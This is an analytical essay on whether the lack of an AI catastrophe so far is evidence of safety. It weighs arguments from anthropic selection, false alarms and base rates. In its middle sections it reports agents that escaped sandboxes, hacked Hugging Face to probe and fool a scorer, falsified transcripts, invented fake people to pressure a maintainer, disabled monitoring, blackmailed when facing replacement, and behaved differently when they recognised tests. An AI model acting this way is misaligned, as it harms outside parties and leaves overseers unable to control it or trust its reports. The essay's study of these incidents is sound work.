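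### Warnings that come too early

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responds to the many people who conclude from the absence of a catastrophe that those who urged caution were wrong and can now be ignored. One argument he criticizes was made against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models. By his account, the bill's opponents said that safety campaigners had worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then about models trained with ten times as many, and had been wrong both times, so there was no reason to believe them about the next tenfold increase.

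Alexander compares this to a patient experimenting with an untested drug. His doctor advises against taking 100 mg, because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. By now the patient thinks his doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor made no false predictions, because he said only that 250 mg might kill the patient, and he was right that some dose would.

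The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose one theory gives each new model a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival theory gives it no chance. If you start out thinking the two theories equally likely, three releases without a catastrophe should lower your confidence in the 2% theory from 50% to about 48.5%. (Alexander uses these figures for the risk that Russia would launch a nuclear strike in response to new Western weapons in Ukraine.) Dismissing the 2% theory on that evidence would be an arithmetic mistake, even if AI is in fact safe.

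The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety when the danger depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at one of its next ten steps in capability, each equally likely, and an 80% chance that it never will. The risk at the first step is 2%. If five steps pass without a catastrophe, the total remaining risk falls from 20% to 11%, but the risk at the sixth step is 2.2%, slightly more than at the first. Anyone who had good reason to test the first model for danger therefore has at least as good a reason to test the sixth.

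Alexander also describes a case where his argument does not apply. He imagines Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win, but they win several times and democracy survives. Her case differs from the doctor's because a drug's toxicity rises with the dose, while the chance of a dictatorship does not have to rise with each election. We should trust her less each time, and how much less depends on how confident she was. Suppose you are evenly split between her estimate of 90% and yours of practically zero, which makes your overall figure 45%. After three Republican wins that democracy survives, that figure should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, the same three wins would hardly change your estimate.

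People who were nearly certain that some model now in everyday use would cause a disaster have therefore lost most of their credibility. Those who said there was a small chance should also lose some, but slowly. Sixty releases without a disaster would reduce confidence in the 2% theory from 50% to 23%. Someone who keeps giving the same warning of a small risk about every model, without ever giving a reason to expect the risk to rise, gradually becomes more like Penny than like the doctor.

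The comparison with the doctor fits warnings about extinction only if that risk rises with capability. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. That is hard to dispute, but it is a much weaker claim than that sufficiently capable AI will kill everyone. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but many people who accept that AI will become powerful deny that it must become uncontrollable. Those who warn of extinction have to explain why more capable AI would be more likely to cause it.

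His argument also mainly defends safety checks. Testing a model before using it may take few resources, while refusing to build it could mean giving up a cure, and a seriously ill patient may have good reason to accept a higher dose under supervision. So early false alarms are a bad reason to skip the next safety test, but showing that a company should not train the next model at all requires a further argument. The wider record of warnings about new technologies is also evidence of how much to trust such forecasts.

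### Nobody observes their own extinction

Some philosophers and scientists think that a record without catastrophes is misleading because nobody can look back on human extinction. Everyone who examines the past finds that humanity has survived, however great the danger was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk from disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that we could not have observed because we would not be here.

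They illustrate the point with a simple model. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. There is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption with survivors, so people exist afterwards in 55% of cases. An eruption has happened in only 5 out of 55 of those cases, or one in eleven, although its true chance was 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to reliably estimate the chance of events that would certainly wipe us out. If they are right, four years without extinction are no evidence that AI cannot cause it.

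Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors will find fewer eruptions in the record than the real danger would lead them to expect, but life's long survival is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so people can estimate the risk from the historical record in the ordinary way.

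He illustrates this with two characters. Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions could have ended all life before he was born. Jill lives on Mars, where she would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill estimates the danger from how often eruptions occur in Earth's volcanic record, and no one would accuse her of bias. Jack has the same record. He knows only one more thing, that he is Jack and not Jill, and this has nothing to do with volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

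The factor of 5.5 doesn't suit Jack's problem because it is for predicting how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true chance is 50%. Jack wants to estimate the true chance from the eruptions he has found. Thomas compares him to a man who tosses a coin many times to see whether it is fair. The man's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it never does. The dog's silence is some evidence that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, it gives him no further evidence about the coin. Likewise, once Jack has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about how often they happen.

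Thomas admits that part of his argument is controversial, because it relies on a view that philosophers dispute about how to treat chances when the outcome affects how many people will exist. But the inference "I exist, so the danger must have been low" is more reasonable than it may sound, provided that we know something about how the survivors entered the sample. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians whether or not it worked. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be impressive evidence. Nearly all the people now judging AI were alive before ChatGPT existed, so they are more like the young people who happened to survive.

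The dispute matters little when the record covers only a few years. In the illustrative example, four years without a catastrophe reduced the total danger from 30% to 25.6%. If every catastrophe killed everyone and Ćirković and colleagues were entirely right, those years would provide no evidence of safety and the total would stay at 30%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. The difference would be smaller if some catastrophes left survivors, because people would be alive to observe them.

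Longer records can support much stronger conclusions, but only about older dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They also tested whether observer selection could have distorted this result. In their simplest model, it changed the limits by less than a factor of two. It caused severe distortion only if intelligent observers needed a very long and almost fixed time to appear, which the researchers thought implausible.

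Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that there is no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face. They mention nuclear and biological warfare, and AI belongs in the same group. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival should not reassure us about AI, because AI has existed for only the last few of those years.

### What a billion users have tested

The strongest case for treating the absence of a catastrophe as serious evidence starts from the scale of use. More than a billion people, in almost every country, have used generative AI. They include criminals, fanatics and teenagers, and many users have tried hard to make the models misbehave, in more varied ways than any laboratory could arrange. *Missing data as data* illustrates the general point with burglary: we can be more confident that burglary is rare if 99% of a city's residents have reported no burglaries than if only 10% have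 reported at all. If ordinary access to a chatbot were enough to cause a catastrophe, one would probably have happened by now.

If one user in ten million were both willing and, with a chatbot's help, able to kill a large share of humanity, a billion users would include about a hundred such people. Since no one has done it, we can all but reject the idea that today's widely available models make mass killing easy. The same goes for any theory that catastrophe was likely to come early. Someone who gave a 10% probability to the theory that AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year should, after four years without one, give it less than 1%.

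A defender of AI can add that the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022, so the years without a catastrophe have covered a wide range of abilities. Someone who thought in 2022 that the dangerous level lay just above ChatGPT has been proved wrong, and she should not simply move the threshold to just above the newest model and keep her estimate the same. If she does this after every release, no experience could correct her claim. In the example with ten steps, getting through five without a catastrophe cuts the remaining risk almost in half, and an honest pessimist has to accept that reduction.

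This is a good argument, and it answers many of the cruder fears about present systems, but it does less to show that the remaining risk is small. Each of a billion users tests these systems, but each will also create another chance for something to go wrong next year. If a catastrophe would affect everyone at once, the useful measure is how many years have passed without one. Four years without a catastrophe, taken alone and treated as similar trials, rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Anyone who thinks the yearly risk is below 1% must therefore be relying on something else, such as knowledge of what present models cannot do.

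Users have not tested everything that companies do. Most people ask for help with an email or some code, and they never see the models that a company is still training. A system that would be dangerous only if it could run for weeks unsupervised would look harmless in a short conversation, and so would one that behaved well because people were watching it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is substantial evidence that using today's public models won't cause one. A company that cites the same record to argue that its next model is safe has to show that the new model will share whatever kept the old ones from causing a catastrophe. Smaller failures in the old models may be evidence about whether it will.

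## Do the failures of today's systems tell us about larger ones?

A doctor who suspects that a patient's arteries are narrowing expects him to feel chest pain on the stairs before he has a heart attack. The pain is a precursor, a smaller failure that lets her test her theory before the larger one happens, although a strained muscle can also cause chest pain. The theory that AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals also predicts precursors, and in 2026 researchers saw behaviour that looks like them.

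### What the theory predicted

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system could be dangerous with almost any goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, divides this classic case into two claims. The first is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so being intelligent would not make it kind. The second is that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Similarly, having money and staying alive help a person who wants to open a bakery as well as one who wants to climb Everest.

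If the claim about intermediate goals is right, we should expect a capable misaligned system to seek access beyond what its task requires, resist people who try to correct it or switch it off, and deceive them when honesty would get in its way. Omohundro, for example, thought a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines unless its designers took special care. The theory tied this behaviour to capability rather than to a date, because a system has to model its situation fairly well before deception or extra access can serve its goal.

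Bostrom argued that a weak system that could foresee being corrected might behave well until it was strong enough to get away with misbehaving. The theory therefore allows for precursors but doesn't guarantee them, which makes it harder to refute and also limits how much precursors support it when they appear.

### What happened in 2026

The largest documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, most of them meant to run alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around these restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,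 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as set, and within hours they had found a way to get the right answers by cheating. They then reasoned that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their authority but carried on, while others refused to take part.

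The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate case in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

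Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) described Anthropic's fourth case of a model entering other organisations' systems without permission. Later that September, Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reported on investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers. Some of those incidents may turn out to be trivial, so the figure in the title is not a count of break-ins. In November California sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

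These cases closely fit the theory's prediction that AI systems will seek access as an intermediate goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and other means of access that might help the group later.

The match is weaker for deception. AISI's agent did try to deceive a real person. At OpenAI, agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, but they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

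The evidence for resistance to correction is weaker still. In a 2025 experiment, leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. But the AI researcher Owain Evans notes in his slides that the scenario was artificial and that the models would blackmail even if nobody was going to replace them, which suggests that self-preservation isn't the whole explanation. AISI ended all of its runs within an hour of the first alert, and does not report that any agent resisted. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a more worrying case. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit cites an OpenAI disclosure from October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

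### From small failures to large ones

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Dung (2023) argues for treating failures like these as evidence about stronger systems. His examples are chatbots that insult people or confidently state falsehoods, and game-playing agents that score points in ways their designers never intended.

1. Some of today's systems are misaligned.
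2. Misalignment is the default result of machine learning and does not depend on one particular design.
3. More capable systems could do more harm if misaligned, and would be harder to align.
4. Therefore the risk from misalignment grows as AI becomes more capable.

The second premise rests on how developers build these systems. They reward some outputs during training rather than writing a goal into the program, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

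The third premise makes two claims. The first, that a more capable system can do more damage, is easy to accept. The second, that stronger systems would be harder to align, depends on a further assumption that whatever causes today's failures will persist or get worse as capability rises. A car that shudders at 30 miles an hour because of a loose wheel will shudder worse at 70, but one that shudders because it is in too high a gear will run smoothly once it speeds up.

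OpenAI's account of the July attack supports the comparison to a loose wheel. The company says that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages, and training reinforced some of the probing. The boat that circled endlessly ten years earlier did so for a similar reason, since in both cases training rewarded a result without checking how the system got it. But this is one company's analysis of a few models, and it can't rule out that a better training method would remove the cause.

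A forum commenter who writes as suspected spinozist defends the other view, arguing that developers have already fixed many of the notable failures or could fix them with a little work. Others, the commenter says, came from developers' own incentives, as when a model flattered its users, and few happened because alignment was technically too hard. If so, today's failures are mostly evidence of haste. That would weaken Dung's argument about the difficulty of alignment but not remove the danger, because haste can also persist, particularly among companies racing one another.

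Market forces are another reason today's failures might not predict larger ones. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying in 2023 that customers and regulators would exert "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems". Dung's own finding that misalignment tends to make a system less useful gives this some support. But customers can complain only about faults they notice, and a system that deceived them successfully would look like a good product. Researchers have not settled the matter. In an informal 2021 survey, also described by Transformer, some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%.

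### Were the failures products of the tests?

Faulty tests explain part of what happened. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. At OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that breaks rules only when its task is impossible is less worrying than one that also breaks them when it isn't. But AISI found that in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. Weak security also doesn't explain why an agent would try to get past its limits. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the July breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

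California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calls the attack the predictable result of the company's culture of putting growth before safety (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His explanation is compatible with misalignment, though he presents it as an alternative. It was predictable that the models would exploit a weak test environment only if such models tend to exploit weaknesses, and the theory of misalignment is about that tendency.

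Defenders of AI can also point out that the damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. Precursors are small by definition, however, so the reason for the limited damage matters more than its size. One reason is that the agents had a narrow aim. A Hugging Face investigator, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct that AISI saw "genie behavior". Genies in folklore grant wishes by means the wisher would never have chosen, and if the wish is large enough, they can do great harm without malice.

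Alert people limited the damage at AISI, and the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Vigilance is a less reassuring limit on harm than an agent's narrow aim, because a more capable agent might invent more convincing fake people.

A stronger defence is that engineers find faults and correct them, so later systems should be safer. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The staff who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected software, which happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs. OpenAI then tightened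 its security, but another agent escaped during training on 20 September. California's complaint says that OpenAI noticed within minutes, though the run continued for two more hours. Noticing in minutes instead of weeks is progress, but the new barriers still failed to contain the agent.

Outsiders can't easily check how many faults a company has corrected, because they don't know how many it has found. According to IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI had disclosed 27 losses of control but kept quiet about an episode in which its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the episode only after independent researchers had published their findings.

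A correction's value for later systems depends on whether it addresses the cause of the failure. Blocking the route that agents used in July stops them from using it again, but it does not change what training rewards. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy would reliably fix the root cause. OpenAI has begun to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken. If that works on more capable models, it would be good evidence that Dung's link can be broken.

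There is good evidence for the remaining reply, that behaviour produced in a test may not occur in ordinary use. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system checked tens of millions of coding sessions by its own staff's agents over five months. None triggered the most severe alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because people were deliberately testing the system. If there were 30 million sessions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of the most severe failures at one in ten million sessions, provided the monitor recognises them. OpenAI also repeated its hacking exercises with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour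 outside tests.

This should reassure people who use today's products, but it is weaker evidence about the next models, because the sessions took place before the summer's more persistent agents existed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of those agents, when staff used it for long tasks, failed in ways that none of the company's tests had revealed. OpenAI suspended access while it built new safeguards. The company warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

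### When a model can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A clean test result from such a car is almost no evidence that it runs clean on the road. An AI model may learn to recognize tests from its training, so it could also behave better during them without anyone programming it to.

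Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in nine out of ten tests that it does not recognise as tests, and a safe model never misbehaves. If the dangerous model recognises none of the tests, one test without misbehaviour favours safety by a likelihood ratio of ten to one. If it recognises some tests and behaves well in all of those, the ratio is lower.

| Share of tests the dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes a test | How strongly one clean test favours safety |
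|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 2% | 11.8% | 8.5 to 1 |
| 20.6% | 28.5% | 3.5 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The figures of 2% and 20.6% come from work that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They measure how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, which increased during one experimental training run. The table counts every mention as recognition and is based on the assumption that recognition always changes the model's behaviour, which the experiment did not establish. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. More recent evidence doesn't include a comparable percentage, but OpenAI says the agents behind the July attack frequently reasoned about how the scorer would judge them.

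Bad results can also be misleading if the model recognizes a test. A model that treats a situation as fiction may do things it would not do otherwise, just as many gentle people shoot strangers in video games. AISI can't yet say when its agent believed its actions were real. There is less doubt in the Hugging Face case, because one agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

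Häggström, a mathematician, thinks that the problem undermines safety testing altogether. Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but they can trust the results only if the model is neither able nor inclined to deceive them. Since that is part of what they are testing for, he calls the procedure circular and "strictly speaking, useless". He adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that testing is itself risky because it requires running the model.

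Later events support his August 2025 warning about the risk of testing. Within a year, OpenAI's and AISI's agents had acted against outsiders during tests. His point about finite testing is weaker, because it applies equally to drugs and aircraft, which people test to good effect. The serious objection is circularity, which shows that passing a test cannot certify a model as safe. But calling tests "useless" goes too far. A failure can still reveal a fault, as it did in July, and developers can compare test results with how a model behaves at work when nothing suggests it is being tested.

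They can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this safeguard may weaken as models improve. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI research, published in November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's chief scientist has also written, in an essay the company published, that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

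### How far the failures should shift the odds

Four years without a catastrophe lowered the woman's estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous from 30% to 25.6% in the earlier example. Suppose she now learns about the failures of 2026. Her new estimate depends on how likely those failures are if AI is dangerous, compared with how likely they are if it is safe. "Safe" here means that AI will never cause a catastrophe, though it may still misbehave.

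| How many times likelier the failures are if AI is dangerous | Her probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 25.6% |
| 1.1 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 5 | 63% |

If the ratio is two, a few months of failures outweigh four years without a catastrophe, but if it is 1.1, they don't, and she ends up less worried than she was in 2022. People who agree on every fact about July can therefore disagree about what those facts mean because they assume different ratios.

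The argument for a low ratio is that reward-based training has produced cheating for a decade. Someone who expected AI to be safe, but knew about the boat, would have expected more capable agents to cheat in more elaborate ways. If she gave such failures a 90% chance under safety and a 99% chance under danger, her ratio would be 1.1. The argument for a higher ratio is that some of the failures are harder to explain as ordinary cheating. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another organised an attack on an outside company, and an agent invented people to wear down a stranger. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. If the chances were 40% under safety and 80% under danger, the ratio would be two.

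Pessimists have to be consistent about whether danger would show itself early or stay hidden, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Anyone who would have explained a spotless record by saying that the system was biding its time has given a good deal of weight to hidden danger, and must give correspondingly less to danger that shows itself early.

It would also be a mistake to apply the ratio again for every incident, because the incidents, like successive releases, are not independent evidence. If they were, ten incidents at a ratio of two would take her from 25.6% to 99.7%. But once she has learned that agents trained in this way will break rules to finish a task, an eleventh example adds little.

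A ratio of five looks too high, because it implies that safe AI would seldom have failed like this, and OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to familiar causes. A ratio of exactly one is also hard to defend, because the theory specifically predicted attempts to gain unauthorised access years before any system could make them. The next models should help to decide between 1.1 and two. The ratio should fall if they are more capable but break out less often under the same conditions, since that would mean the cause is not growing with capability. It should rise if they break out more often despite the new training. Her answer would still depend on her initial forecast of 30%, and the failures are not evidence of whether that forecast was any good.

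## How far can predictions of harm from AI be trusted?

When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days on which she gave that figure. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. We can only ask how earlier warnings about technology turned out, and what the people who study AI believe and why. Many critics think the record of earlier warnings is bad enough to justify distrusting predictions of harm from AI.

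### Moral panics

In a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen claimed that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Yann LeCun made a similar point in a public debate that year. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press, and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going at 50 kilometres an hour.

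1. People usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

Andreessen and LeCun's argument is weakest in its choice of examples. Nearly all adults who swam in the river as children will say their parents worried too much, but that sample excludes the children who drowned. Lists of foolish warnings have the same gap. They include electric lighting and radio, which people kept, but leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, which many countries banned after the warnings about them had come true. Cars are an odd choice even among technologies that people kept, because they kill more than a million people a year. We accept these deaths because cars are so useful.

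Andreessen admits that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. To support his argument, he would need a fair sample of technologies, chosen by how seriously people warned about them at the time and not by what happened next. If 90 of 100 technologies in that sample had proved harmless, he could conclude that any given warning is probably exaggerated. But the other ten would have been dangerous, and a one-in-ten chance of danger is too high to ignore when the warning is that everyone might die.

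### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to a fair count of false alarms comes from a dispute about regulation. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, looked for cases where governments had acted against a danger that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later research had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

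Four cases passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a blight that did not return. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener they wrongly thought caused cancer in people. They were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The fourth case was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base.

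The swine flu case shows how well-informed people can get a forecast wrong. Some experts believed that major flu epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Others thought that the worst strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and the Spanish flu had struck in 1918. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Each of these patterns rested on only a handful of cases. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

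About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers. Critics had dismissed the fear of acid rain, for example, but acid rain did damage sensitive spruce forests in the eastern United States. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most of the others were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases in which the critics had looked at only one of several risks.

We can't infer how often warnings in general are false from the four false alarms in 88 cases, because Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms and excluded any that never led to regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it isn't among the four because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of overregulation, but not in an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. The classification also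 dates from 2007 (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*), and later research may have settled some of the open cases.

The review is still awkward for Andreessen. Critics of regulation supplied many of its examples and were free to pick the most foolish warnings they could find, yet about a third of the warnings in the collection were correct. But the review has little bearing on forecasts of extinction, because it covers chemicals, foods, diseases and similar hazards, which researchers can study in animals or in people already exposed.

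### Earlier predictions of the end of civilisation

Critics can avoid the problem of the missing disasters by looking only at predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a strong case that such predictions keep failing. In the disarmament debates of the early 1930s, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the theory that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, but food is more abundant now than it was then.

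The essay covers about eight predictions of this kind. The predicted causes are the weapons of the next war, nuclear explosions, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If we treat these as eight independent predictions that all failed, the method surgeons use to estimate risk after a series of operations without complications rules out only a success rate above 31% for such predictions.

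Several of the eight predictions have not failed. The three about nuclear weapons describe what would follow a nuclear war, which nobody has fought since 1945. Palladium does offer evidence against one of them. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere much faster than the models behind nuclear winter had predicted. This is a good challenge to the forecast because it tests the mechanism, but it has nothing to do with how many other forecasts were wrong. The prediction about pollution came with demands for cleaner industry, which most rich countries then made compulsory. The prediction about global warming covers decades that are still to come. This leaves three clear failures, which are too few to establish a rule.

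Statesmen and scientists have sincerely expected the end of civilisation for reasons that turned out to be poor, so the fact that many clever people now expect it from AI is weak evidence on its own. Palladium accepts that we should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning.

### Three warnings about generative AI

Warnings about AI itself are a closer comparison, and some are old enough to check against what happened. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. At that point it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

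Anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since then, and the widespread misuse that OpenAI feared did not come from it. OpenAI had warned only of a possibility and called the delay an experiment, so this was not a confident prediction that failed. Its broader worry looks better in hindsight, because several years after the warning, criminals do use later language models to write phishing emails.

The warnings about elections were more definite. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the gravest global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Billions of people could vote that year. Some deepfakes appeared, including phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than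 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and a fake can influence voters without a fact-checker seeing it, but nobody has shown that deepfakes decided a national election in 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about dangers over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 83% still thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other danger on the list. The elections of the previous twelve months were a reason to be a little less worried, though the researchers may be right about the next thirty years.

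The third warning is that chatbots could help people without scientific training to make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models, without the models' usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to ask for.

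Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. There were signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

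Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result when they tested novices on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Someone who had seen only this study would have expected language models to help much more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, gives one reason for the gap in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where the whole thing collapses if one piece is in the wrong place.

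The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot would let almost anyone make a virus, since 73 of the 77 participants who had a chatbot failed. It is weaker evidence about later models. It also did not test trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

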